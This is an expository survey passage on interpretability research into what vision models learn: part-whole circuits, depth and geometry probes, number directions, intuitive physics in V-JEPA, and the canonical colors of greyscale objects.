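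The reply is right that the network has stored something, but the objection still raises doubt about what it has stored. A network that connects tracks with trains has learned a true regularity, that trains usually stand on tracks. It may not have learned what distinguishes a train from its surroundings, and testing it on a photograph of a locomotive in a museum hall would help show whether it has. Niu and colleagues raised a similar doubt about language models when they argued that the fully connected layers store patterns of words and not knowledge. In both cases, correct answers on typical examples are not enough to show which regularity the model used.

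## Do vision models know how parts make up wholes?

The fact triple (car, has part, wheel) is one of the easier facts to look for in a vision model because a photograph of a car usually shows its wheels too. Most facts about a car, such as where its maker is based, relate it to something outside the picture. If a network has separate units for cars and wheels, as it may, a researcher can examine the weights that connect them. This makes "a car has wheels" the closest visual counterpart to a fact that relates two things, although nothing in a photograph represents "has".

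A classifier may not need to learn how parts make up a whole. It could learn that pictures with wheels, windows and shiny metal, in any arrangement, tend to have the label "car", and it would usually be right.

### Units that respond to parts

In 2017, David Bau, Bolei Zhou and others introduced Network Dissection, a method for naming units. They used pictures in which people had labeled areas as colors, textures, materials, parts, objects or scenes. For each unit $k$, they marked the areas $M_k$ where its activity was in its top 0.5%. They compared these with the areas $L_c$ that people had given the label $c$, such as "wheel", across all pictures $x$:

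$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, so a "wheel" unit can pass even if most of the area it marks shows something else.

Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended the method in 2020 by describing units with logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Formulas fit many units better than single words do. But they combine labels at the same place in the picture and have no term for "above" or "part of", so a formula such as "wheel OR window" can't show whether the unit responds only when the wheel is below the window.

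A good overlap score also doesn't prove that a unit detects the part it is named after. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied units in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. One unit is most active for pictures of dog heads. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah asks how anyone could tell that it isn't detecting snouts, or fur that grows only on heads. One way is to start from noise and adjust the pixels step by step to make the unit as active as possible. For this unit, the resulting picture combined a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the layout of a head. Everything in such a picture is there because it raised the unit's activity, so the method gives causal evidence that labeled photographs can't.

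Many units are harder to name. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In his 2020 slides, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units quite well.

### The car circuit

Olah and colleagues also read the weights between units. In a convolutional network, the activity of a car unit at position $p$ is roughly

$$a_{\text{car}}(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b + \sum_{u}\sum_{\delta} W_u(\delta)\, a_u(p+\delta)\Big)$$

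Here $u$ runs over the units of the previous layer, $\delta$ runs over a small grid of positions around $p$, such as 5 × 5, and $b$ is a constant. Activity in unit $u$ at position $\delta$ raises the car unit's activity if the weight $W_u(\delta)$ is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The weights between each pair of units therefore form a small map that a person can view as an image.

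Olah and colleagues found that one unit in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah calls the unit's weights "a recipe for a car" and adds a third input, a car-body unit, which contributes almost everywhere in the grid, especially in the lower part.

A simplified version with two rows and invented numbers shows how the weights encode the arrangement.

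| Input unit | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 2 | 0 |
| Car body | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wheels | 0 | 2 |

Suppose each input unit has an activity of 1 wherever its part appears, and the body fills both rows. An upright car then gives 2 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 = 5.5. If the windows and wheels swap places, the total falls to 1.5. If the weights for windows and wheels were 1 in both rows, the total would be 3.5 either way, and the unit would detect a car's parts in any order.

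The real maps are also slightly simplified. InceptionV1 computes many of these connections in two steps with a threshold between them, and the published maps show the two steps multiplied together, without the threshold.

In the next layer, the network spreads the information about cars over several units that mainly respond to dogs, with no separate car unit. Olah and colleagues suggest that this saves units, and that it works because cars and dogs rarely appear together. It also makes the information about cars harder to locate, because a researcher who named the layer's units one by one would find dog detectors and might miss that they also respond to cars.

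The same network detects dog heads through separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right. The pathways run over three layers, and each suppresses the other. Later units respond to both directions. Units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. This surprised Olah and colleagues, because the network could have relied on "a jumble" of eyes, fur and snout. When they removed the unit for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

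Detecting parts seems to need units that compare neighboring positions. Each InceptionV1 layer has parallel branches with filters of different sizes. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that in one layer, the branch with 5 × 5 filters accounted for roughly 40–60% of each animal-part feature. Color features depended largely on the 1 × 1 branch, whose filters cover a single position.

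### Three claims about parts

People who say that a network "knows" a car's parts may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Units respond to parts | A unit is active for many kinds of wheel and inactive for similar things, such as plates |
| A detector for the whole combines the parts | Weights run from the part units to the car unit, and removing the part units weakens its response |
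| The model represents the arrangement | The response changes when the same parts appear in different places |

The car circuit is good evidence that a detector for the whole combines parts, and it shows that one unit is sensitive to their arrangement. But a classifier can get from pixels to a label in many ways, so the label may not depend on that unit. The experiment with right-facing animals is stronger evidence on this point, although the slides give no accuracy figures for it.

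### Classifying without the arrangement

Some networks classify photographs well even though they can't use the overall arrangement. In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built BagNets, which look at a photograph only through small squares. The network computes a score $g_c$ for class $c$ from each square $x_p$ and averages the scores:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} g_c(x_p)$$

A BagNet averages the class evidence from small squares of an image, regardless of their positions, so it can't use the fact that a wheel is below a window unless both fit into one square. With squares of 33 × 33 pixels, its five best guesses still included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. High ImageNet accuracy is therefore no evidence that a network represents how parts fit together.

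Ordinary networks also tolerate a good deal of scrambling. Brendel and Bethge found that VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, still recognised most pictures when they scrambled the layout but kept the local texture. The vision transformer in Burgert and colleagues' tile-shuffling test also kept most of its accuracy.

These results show that many photographs can be classified without using the arrangement of their parts, but not that networks ignore it. A shuffled tile may still contain a whole face, which is often enough to identify an animal. The ResNet50 with basic training lost most of its accuracy in the same test, either because it relied on the layout or because the new edges between tiles disrupted its predictions. A better test would keep the pieces the same and make the correct answer depend on their arrangement.

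### The same pieces, two objects

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognize objects by the arrangement of their parts. It uses an image generator to make pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair built from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Both pictures have the same colors and local textures, so a model can tell them apart only by how the pieces are arranged.

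A model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. There are nine categories, so guessing gets about 1.2% of pairs right. Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models, and the best came close to human scores.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Anagram pairs correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 76.35 | 23.61 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images only | 84.1 | 61.11 |
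| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 74.96 | 77.78 |

BagNets scored near chance, which also shows that the seams between pieces don't reveal the answer. The classifier trained on labels and SigLIP, which trained on captions, are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, yet SigLIP solves more than three times as many pairs. DINOv2 scored high without training on captions, so captions aren't necessary. But DINOv2 and SigLIP trained on far more pictures than a typical ImageNet classifier, so the training objective may not be the only reason for their lead.

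Doshi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside DINOv2. They restricted one layer at a time so that each image patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps of it. In the middle layers, this sharply reduced the number of pairs the model solved. When they instead blocked only the nearby patches, the score hardly changed. DINOv2 therefore uses long-range attention to recognize what the pieces show together.

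Training a network to rely more on shape and less on texture improved its anagram score only slightly. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that recent studies increasingly find human-like use of shape in vision models, but preferring shape to texture isn't the same as being sensitive to how parts are arranged.

The anagrams are limited as evidence about parts because their pieces are squares. A square that shows part of a wolf's ear in one picture may show part of an elephant's leg in the other. A model that solves the pair has used the arrangement of the pieces, but it may not have divided either animal into body parts such as ears and legs.

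### Matching parts across pictures

Self-supervised encoders carry information about the parts of objects. If a researcher takes the vector of an image patch on one cat's ear and finds the most similar vector in a picture of another cat, that vector often comes from the second cat's ear. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work that used this similarity to mark the same parts in several pictures at once. It also reports that the image patches most similar to a given one tend to lie on the same object.

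Matching ears across pictures shows that the encoder represents what kind of part an image patch contains, and similarity within a picture shows that it also represents which patches belong together. A network would need both kinds of representation to store the fact that ears belong to cats, but neither is itself a record of that fact.

### Relations between whole objects

The most detailed study of a relation inside a vision transformer is about sameness. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) showed models two simple objects, each with one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colors. The models had to decide whether the objects matched in both shape and color. In a harder task, the models saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither.

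Each object fit exactly into one image patch or a block of four, so the researchers knew which vectors belonged to which object, much as researchers studying language models know which tokens name the subject of a prompt. They fine-tuned several encoders on 6,400 pictures per task. CLIP and DINOv2 were right on at least 97% of new pictures in both tasks. A network of the same design without pretraining did no better than chance on the harder task.

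CLIP's early layers mostly moved information within each object. Attention between the two objects in a pair peaked at layer 5 or 6, followed by attention between pairs. When Lepori and colleagues edited an object's vectors in the early layers to replace its color with another object's, leaving its shape unchanged, the model's answer changed to match. From layer 5 onwards, these edits no longer had this effect.

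They then looked for the relation itself with a linear probe, which learned one direction in vector space for "same" and another for "different". At layer 5, adding the "different" direction to the vectors of a matching pair reliably made the model treat the pair as different. Adding "same" to a pair that already matched had little effect. In deeper layers, the probe still read the relation correctly, but the intervention stopped working. In their counting experiment, Huang and Chang found a similar gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses.

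The relation was fairly independent of the objects. The comparison still worked when the researchers inserted artificial colors, made by adding the vectors of two real colors, but it failed with random vectors. DINOv2 gave similar results, while other encoders mostly lacked clear "same" and "different" directions.

So a vision transformer can represent a relation separately from the things it relates, and use it. But the relation here is between separate objects. The models also learned the task from labeled examples, so the experiment doesn't show that DINOv2 had a "same" direction before fine-tuning. A network without earlier training failed, which suggests only that the earlier training helped. Extra training signals could partly replace it. When Lepori and colleagues added one loss that separated shape from color and another that enforced the order of attention, such a network reached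 94.1% on the harder task.

### Parts among sparse features

Recent studies have looked for parts in DINOv2 with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a vector from a few active features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found a group of features for details of animal faces, including ears, eyebrows and cheeks. Another group marked the undersides of birds, zebras, cats and airplanes, which suggests that some features represent a position on an object, whatever the object is. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared several models and found geometric features active only in DINOv2, including features for the top faces of boxes, the corners of box-like objects and the brims of domes.

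The largest of these studies, *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), extracted 32,000 features from DINOv2. The researchers trained a linear classifier and measured how much each feature contributed to each class. For many classes, the top features included ones for the object and its parts, as well as a type they call "Elsewhere". An "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits is active on image patches around the rabbit but not on the rabbit. When the researchers removed the rabbit from the picture, the feature switched off, so it doesn't simply detect grass. DINOv2 evidently represents which image patches belong to the object.

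These features don't always give a reliable list of parts, though. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested whether features identify the same part in different animals and vehicles. They described each labeled region, such as a leg or a wheel, by the features active in it, then searched other pictures for the region with the most similar description. Their own method divides a picture into regions and gives each image patch exactly one of 1,024 learned concepts. With this method, the closest region showed the same part in 79.7% of cases, compared with 41–58% for three sparse autoencoders trained on the same DINOv2 vectors.

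A baseline method that used only which part labels tend to occur together scored 43.9%. Pardyl and colleagues' method scored much higher, so DINOv2's vectors must contain information about which part is which, beyond what kind of thing the part comes from. One of the three sparse autoencoders scored slightly below the baseline. A researcher who had used only that one might have concluded that DINOv2 stores little more than which parts tend to occur together.

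Some of the neat division into parts also comes from the method, which Pardyl and colleagues trained to produce compact, distinct regions. DINOv2 has no step that does this. According to *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (2026), information about parts is already latent in self-supervised features, but a standard vision transformer never groups its image patches into parts.

Attempts to recover the whole hierarchy have gone badly so far. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) adds modules to a small DINOv2 to sort its image patches into objects and parts without labels. One version finds objects first and then divides them, and the other finds parts first and then groups them. On photographs with labeled parts, the two versions located only 2.2% and 1.7% of the parts. They found both a part and its object for less than 1% of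 all the parts, and in those cases they assigned the part to the right object 96–98% of the time. The first version also looks for parts only inside an object it has already found, so its design accounts for part of its high score.

This failure may come from the added modules rather than from DINOv2. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues point out that a chair can be one object, or a back, a seat and legs, or many small surfaces, and that nothing in the training loss favors one division over another. When they used a language model to answer questions about pictures, it did slightly better with DINOv2's ungrouped vectors (49.3%) than with the best grouped ones (48.6%), probably because the grouping discarded useful information.

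### More than co-occurrence, less than a relation

Co-occurrence alone cannot explain these results, though a sceptic could say that networks only detect things that occur together and that people then describe the result as parts and wholes. If co-occurrence were enough, the car unit would have the same weights for wheels at the top and at the bottom of its grid, and DINOv2 could not tell the wolf from the elephant. The car unit's weights store a typical arrangement, which the network acquired in training, and for some categories there is also evidence that the output depends on this arrangement. The photograph shows how this car is arranged, but only the weights hold the pattern for cars in general, as with recognising a dog.

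A network can detect a typical arrangement without representing a part-whole relation. Cars stand on roads almost as reliably as they have wheels, and a unit that detected asphalt below wheels would work the same way as the car unit. To represent wheels as parts of a car, a network also has to separate what belongs to the car from what is next to it. The "Elsewhere" features and the similarity between image patches on the same object suggest that DINOv2 does this to some extent.

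Fel and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.28) between how often two features are active together and how similar their directions are. They counted features as active together only when both were active at the same position. Wheels and windows occupy different positions, so the result is little evidence against storing the relation between them by co-occurrence.

The evidence best supports the conclusion that some vision models store part-whole structure as separate recipes, one for cars and another for dog heads. This is stored knowledge of how particular things look. There is no comparable evidence for a general "has part" relation that a researcher could switch on while keeping the object fixed, as Agarwal did with "capital" and "language" in language models. Researchers could look for one with Lepori and colleagues' method, but they would need pairs of pictures in which the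 same two things are part and whole in one picture but merely neighbors in the other, such as a wheel mounted on a car and a wheel leaning against it.

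## Do vision models hold regularities of space, number and motion?

The car circuit stores a pattern for one kind of object, but other regularities apply to almost everything a camera can record. For example, near objects hide what is behind them, and a ball that rolls behind a screen still exists.

Fact triples are a poor way to state these regularities. The rule that objects persist when hidden applies to balls, cats and cars alike, and what it implies depends on the scene. The rule has no single subject to corrupt, so a researcher has to check whether a model follows it in many different cases.

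### Depth and surface orientation

A small ball near the camera and a large ball further away can produce the same picture, so to estimate distance from one photograph, a person or a network has to know something about how large things usually are or how rooms are usually laid out.

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, tested whether frozen encoders carry this kind of information. They trained one probe to predict the depth of every pixel and another to predict the direction in which the surface faces there. Each probe was a small convolutional network that read features from several layers, since there is no clear reason why geometry should be linearly decodable from a single one. The photographs showed indoor scenes (the NYUv2 dataset) or single objects (NAVI). If $d_j$ is the true depth of pixel $j$ and $\hat d_j$ the predicted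 depth, the score is

$$\delta_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\max\left(\frac{\hat d_j}{d_j}, \frac{d_j}{\hat d_j}\right) < 1.25\right]$$

The table gives the percentage of correct pixels for Base-size encoders. For a chair 2 metres away, any distance estimate between 1.6 and 2.5 metres counts as correct. An orientation prediction counts as correct if it is within 11.25 degrees of the true value.

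| Encoder | Training | Depth, rooms | Depth, objects | Orientation, rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images only | 93.4 | 68.8 | 62.0 |
| DeiT III | Class labels | 86.9 | 59.7 | 39.6 |
| DINO | Images only | 80.4 | 56.6 | 49.1 |
| MAE | Images only | 67.9 | 36.3 | 44.6 |
| CLIP | Captions | 52.1 | 25.0 | 28.9 |

Models evidently don't need captions for this, and CLIP, which is trained on them, did worst. Scores have risen since. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) reports 98.1% on the same indoor photographs for a depth model built on the Large version of DINOv3. The set-up differs, so the encoder may not account for the whole gain.

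These scores don't show whether the encoder has learned geometry or the probe has learned to use cues that are visible in the picture. CLIP's results illustrate the problem. El Banani and colleagues found that its depth maps, like MAE's, seemed to reflect rough assumptions such as "floor pixels are close". A probe can learn that from its own depth labels, as long as it can tell which image patches are at the bottom of the picture. The assumption works in rooms but not for objects photographed from all sides, where CLIP's score was less than half as high. DINOv2's score was only about a quarter lower. (The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the object task measures depth on a relative scale.)

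DINOv2 must contribute something, since the same kind of probe did so much better with it, but it may provide only good descriptions of outlines, shading and types of object. The probe could then learn from labelled photographs how far away a chair of a certain apparent size tends to be. In that case the encoder stores how to find the cues, while the probe stores what they imply about distance. Testing an untrained encoder would help to separate the encoder's contribution from the probe's, but El Banani and colleagues' tables don't include one.

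### Matching points across views

A test without a trained probe avoids this problem. El Banani and colleagues took two photographs of the same object from different angles and, for each point in one, found the point in the other with the most similar vector. They kept the 1,000 most distinctive matches, where the best candidate was much more similar than the second best. A match counted as correct if the two points were close together on the object. The table shows the percentage of correct matches by change in viewing angle, using whichever of four layers did best at the widest angles.

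| Encoder | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
| DeiT III | 84.3 | 58.0 | 37.9 | 26.7 |
| DINO | 87.2 | 57.4 | 31.7 | 20.6 |
| MAE | 76.9 | 43.1 | 20.3 | 11.1 |
| CLIP | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 |

Wide angles are harder for any method because the photographs share less of the surface, but an encoder that represented the object's shape in three dimensions should not lose this much. DINOv2 was also poor at matching points in indoor scenes, where its last layer's score fell from 37.0% for small camera turns to 11.2% for turns of more than 60 degrees.

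Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained with captions, matched chair legs to chair legs but often chose the wrong leg when the viewpoint changed. This suggests that its vectors combine the type of part with its position in the picture. Matching one cat's ear to another's is therefore weak evidence of knowledge of space, since a network can do it without representing how the cat is turned. Across all the models tested, success at matching parts correlated more strongly with the depth and orientation scores than with success at matching across views.

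Networks can learn to be more consistent across views. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) describes an adapted model whose matching error stayed low even at extreme angles. The paper also trains a probe to predict surface directions relative to one frame shared by all the photographs, rather than to each camera. It says the probe "merely reads out the geometric structure already present in the feature space", because the encoder is frozen. That claim is too strong, because the probe combines several views through attention and learns from labelled directions, so it could compute some of the geometry itself.

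### Is three always three?

A model may recognize three dots and three raised fingers without representing what they have in common. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, tested 46 encoders for a shared representation across four types of image: handwritten digits, hands with raised fingers, rendered spheres and dots.

Within each type, they paired every picture of two with a similar picture of three and subtracted one vector from the other. If the encoder represents the change from two to three consistently, these differences should all point in roughly the same direction. To compare types, let $\hat v^{S}$ be the average difference for type $S$, such as dots, and let $\Delta_t^{S'}$ be the difference for pair $t$ of type $S'$, such as fingers. The consistency between them is

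$$\mathrm{DC}(S,S') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\cos\left(\Delta_t^{S'},\, \hat v^{S}\right)$$

The score is 1 if the directions are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Sonthalia and colleagues compared each score with the score for random pairs of pictures.

Every encoder had a direction that was more consistent than chance within a single type, but this was true between types in only 46.9% of tests. The four types give 12 comparisons per encoder, because the direction can come from either member of each pair of types.

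| Encoder | Training | Comparisons above chance | Highest value between types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | Class labels | 4 of 12 | 0.05 |
| MAE | Images only | 2 of 12 | 0.34 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 6 of 12 | 0.12 |
| CLIP | Captions | 12 of 12 | 0.29 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 12 of 12 | 0.54 |

DINOv3 connected dots, fingers and spheres with one another, but not with handwritten digits. MAE connected only dots with spheres, perhaps because adding a dot or sphere changes the area covered in the picture as well as the number.

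Encoders with more consistent directions within each type of image also tended to have more consistent directions between types. In these encoders, a direction learned from one type of image was better at separating twos from threes in another. The change from dog to horse carried over between photographs, sketches and other styles in 99.3% of tests. This is presumably because a horse has much the same shape in every style, whereas two dots look nothing like two fingers.

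On this account, knowledge of three requires a model to represent the change from two to three in the same way across unrelated kinds of picture. This standard is better than a probe's accuracy on dots alone, which a model could achieve with a separate rule for dots. But it is too strict about digits, because someone who had never seen Arabic numerals could count and still not connect "3" with three fingers. DINOv3's failure with digits is therefore a failure to learn a notation, and its weak links between dots, fingers and spheres are more relevant to number. The standard is also lenient, because it counts any value reliably above chance. CLIP passed every comparison, but its lowest value was 0.08, so most of the change from two to three was specific to the type of image.

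An earlier study, *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), similarly found that the networks it tested formed clusters ordered by number but failed to transfer what they had learned to new conditions.

### Prediction error as an answer

A video model that predicts hidden content can be tested with violation of expectation, a method from developmental psychology that resembles asking a question. Infants watch two similar scenes, one of which is impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and never coming out. If the infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists take this as a sign that they expected something else.

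Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the method to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. V-JEPA's training hides parts of a clip, and a second network, the predictor, has to predict the encoder's vectors for them. For the test, the researchers hid the future instead. The model received $C$ frames and predicted the vectors of the next $M$. The researchers call the prediction error at time $t$ "surprise":

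$$S_t = \left\lVert\, p_\phi\big(f_\theta(V_{t:t+C})\big) - g_\psi\big(V_{t:t+C+M}\big) \right\rVert_1$$

$V$ is the video, $f_\theta$ the encoder and $p_\phi$ the predictor. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, $g_\psi$, processes the real continuation, and the comparison uses only its vectors for the last $M$ frames. The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. The model gets a pair of videos right if its average error is higher for the impossible one.

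V-JEPA was right for 98% of pairs in IntPhys, which uses simulated scenes with simple objects, but for only 66% in GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62% in InfLevel-lab, which uses filmed scenes. Guessing gives 50%. The following results compare a smaller V-JEPA with the average for 20 untrained networks on single properties.

| Property | Test | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects persist | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
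| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
| Hidden objects persist | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Objects fall without support | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Hidden objects persist | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |

Comparison with the untrained networks shows that V-JEPA acquired most of this ability in training. GRASP is flawed, though, because some of its pairs contain low-level differences that reveal the answer, which let the untrained networks score above 50%. Training brought no significant gain on three GRASP properties: objects keep their color, they can't pass through each other, and they move when hit.

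VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored barely above untrained networks. Garrido and colleagues take this as support for predicting vectors instead, as V-JEPA does, although the two models were also trained on different videos. The amount of video mattered less. V-JEPA still scored over 70% on each IntPhys property when trained on only 128 hours of distinct clips.

The test has almost the same form as Gekhman and colleagues' definition of knowing a fact. The visible frames serve as the question, the two continuations are a right and a wrong answer, and the prediction error is the score for each. The test uses no probe, so no labelled examples can add knowledge. For the persistence of hidden objects, this is strong evidence on all three tests, because the visible frames don't show the ball coming out again, untrained networks fail, and the model's own prediction depends on what it learned.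 One weakness is that Garrido and colleagues chose the number of visible frames that gave the best score for each property. With one fixed number, V-JEPA did somewhat worse but still clearly better than chance.

Prediction is a more limited way to test what a model knows than a text prompt, though. The model only predicts what comes next, and its error covers everything in the frame at once. To isolate one regularity, researchers must make two videos that differ only in whether they follow it.

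### A rule or familiar statistics?

A low error means a continuation resembles what the model learned to predict. The model may have a general rule about objects, or similar sequences may have been common in its training videos.

Garrido and colleagues found that possible events can also produce a high error. The error spikes when an object enters the scene, because nothing in the earlier frames predicts it, and they had to filter out such spikes. The effect of a violation is also small. For hidden objects in IntPhys, the average error was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones. The difference is reliable within matched pairs, but the average error of a single video is weak evidence of whether that video is possible.

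V-JEPA's 98% score on IntPhys is some evidence that the model holds a general rule. It was trained on natural videos, such as cooking tutorials, while IntPhys consists of simulated scenes with random shapes, colors and textures. A model that had only memorized typical kitchen sequences would be unlikely to score that high.

Harder tests give evidence against a fully general rule. *IntPhys 2* (2025) covers similar principles in more complex simulated scenes, and most of the models tested performed at chance, while people were almost perfect. The failures with colliding objects are also evidence, because a model that predicts that a hidden ball will persist but not that a wall will stop it may have learned several separate regularities, each with a limited range. Garrido and colleagues suggest that collisions may be too rare in the training videos, or that a system may have to act on objects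 to learn about them. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, expresses a similar doubt in its title.

Probes give much higher scores than prediction error does. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) adapted the MVP benchmark, which asks written questions about pairs of similar videos. Video encoders can't take text, so the researchers kept only questions that come down to whether an event is possible, dropped the wording and trained probes to predict the answers. An attentive probe on V-JEPA was right about both videos in 95.0% of pairs, and one on VideoMAE-v2 in 89.9%.

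All the retained pairs came from GRASP, InfLevel and IntPhys, which Garrido and colleagues also used for their tests. So VideoMAE-v2 did little better than untrained networks when judged by prediction error, but it carries enough information for a trained probe to separate possible from impossible videos. Either the model has information that its predictions don't reflect, or the probe learned from thousands of labelled clips what impossible events look like in these datasets. When Punzo and colleagues retrained the probes with random labels, the scores collapsed, so the probes weren't simply memorizing, but they could still have learned the rule from the correct labels.

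Punzo and colleagues also shuffled the frames. With *IntPhys 2*, this made no difference to two of the three probes on V-JEPA 2.1, so those two can't have been relying on the path of an object. Repeating a single frame did lower the scores, so the probes needed several frames but not always their order.

### Where video models compute motion

Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, searched for this information layer by layer in V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE-v2 by training linear probes to tell possible from impossible IntPhys videos. In V-JEPA 2, accuracy rose from near 50% to about 85–95% roughly one-third of the way through the encoder, regardless of model size. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined. Punzo and colleagues, who tested only four depths per model, found the best results in the middle to late layers, so the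 exact location depends on the test and the probe.

Joseph and colleagues also made simulated videos of a single rolling ball. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but could not reliably read its direction until the one-third point. Some attention heads in those layers focus on nearby image patches and frames. The researchers blocked this local attention to see what depended on it. In the table, the direction column gives the share of variation that a probe explains, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

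| Attention blocked | Direction | Possible or impossible | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Nearby in space | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Nearby in both, shorter range | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Recognition of still images hardly changed, so the damage was fairly specific to motion. This is causal evidence that local attention helps produce the information. It doesn't show that the model uses the information later, because all three measures came from probes.

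Some psychologists think that people have an "intuitive physics engine", which keeps track of a few quantities, such as direction, and reuses them for many judgments. Joseph and colleagues found no sign of this in V-JEPA 2. Their probes for motion and for possible versus impossible events used directions in vector space that overlapped no more than random ones would. To change the ball's decoded direction of motion, they had to alter dozens of dimensions together. Altering one left an average error of over 80 degrees, while altering all the dimensions they had found reduced it to less than half a degree. Their results favour many task-specific representations over one compact record of the physical state. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) points out that V-JEPA 2's good scores on tasks don't show which physical concepts it encodes or how it organizes them.

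The direction of a rolling ball is also visible in the video, so it fails the first test for stored knowledge. The expectation that a hidden ball will reappear is a better candidate, but it may be stored partly outside the encoder. When Joseph and colleagues trained a new predictor on each layer of V-JEPA 2, the middle layers gave the best results on the violation-of-expectation test. Even the earliest layer did well, although probes on it had been close to chance. They think the predictor itself was learning the regularity. Their maps of where physical information appears cover only the encoder.

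## Do vision models know facts that the image does not show?

A video model that predicts that a hidden ball will reappear has learned something that the visible frames don't contain. Pictures also leave out many facts about objects. A greyscale photograph of a banana doesn't show that bananas are yellow, and no photograph shows that they taste sweet.

A pure vision model can learn such a fact only from its training pictures. Most photographs of bananas show yellow ones. Photographs don't show sweetness, though they do show what sweet things tend to look like, and they show the year a building was finished only if it appears on a sign. An object's typical color, which researchers call its canonical color, is therefore one of the facts an image encoder is most likely to have learned.

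### The color of a grey banana

Chen and colleagues collected up to five pictures of each of 708 kinds of object. Each kind has one of ten color labels, taken from the public database Wikidata. They converted the pictures to greyscale to separate knowing that bananas are yellow from seeing yellow pixels. They then equalised the brightness, giving every picture a similar mix of dark and light, so that a probe couldn't guess "white" for pale objects and "black" for dark ones.

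For each layer of an encoder, the researchers averaged the vectors of the image patches and trained a linear probe to predict the color from that average. They trained the probe on four fifths of the kinds of object and tested it on the remaining fifth. A probe tested on bananas had therefore not been trained on any labelled bananas, though its training data might have included lemons and daffodils. A probe that always answered "white", the most common label, would be right for 13.98% of the kinds.

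The table shows the percentage of correct colors for four sizes of DINOv2, using the best layer of each.

| Weights | Color pictures | Greyscale | Greyscale, brightness equalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 71.1 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| 86 million | 77.0 | 48.6 | 43.8 |
| 304 million | 79.4 | 51.0 | 46.0 |
| 1.1 billion | 80.6 | 51.8 | 48.0 |

Much of the accuracy on ordinary pictures came from the visible color, and brightness added another four or five points. The remaining accuracy was still about three times the baseline.

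Training on captions made little difference. Five Base-size encoders scored between 40.2% and 43.8% on the equalised pictures. DINOv2 scored highest, while CLIP scored 41.5% and MAE 40.3%. These gaps are too small to rank the encoders, since the 95% confidence interval for DINOv2 runs from 37.0% to 50.7%.

### Does the color come from the encoder or the probe?

Chen and colleagues checked whether any trace of the visible color survived the conversion to greyscale. They used pairs of pictures, such as a normal strawberry and a blue one, that other researchers had made to study conflicts between sight and memory in vision-language models. After conversion, a probe for the color in the recolored picture did little better than its baseline. Probes for the canonical color did clearly better than their own baseline, and about equally well on the recolored and the original pictures. The remaining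 signal therefore matches the color strawberries usually have, even when the picture had shown a blue one.

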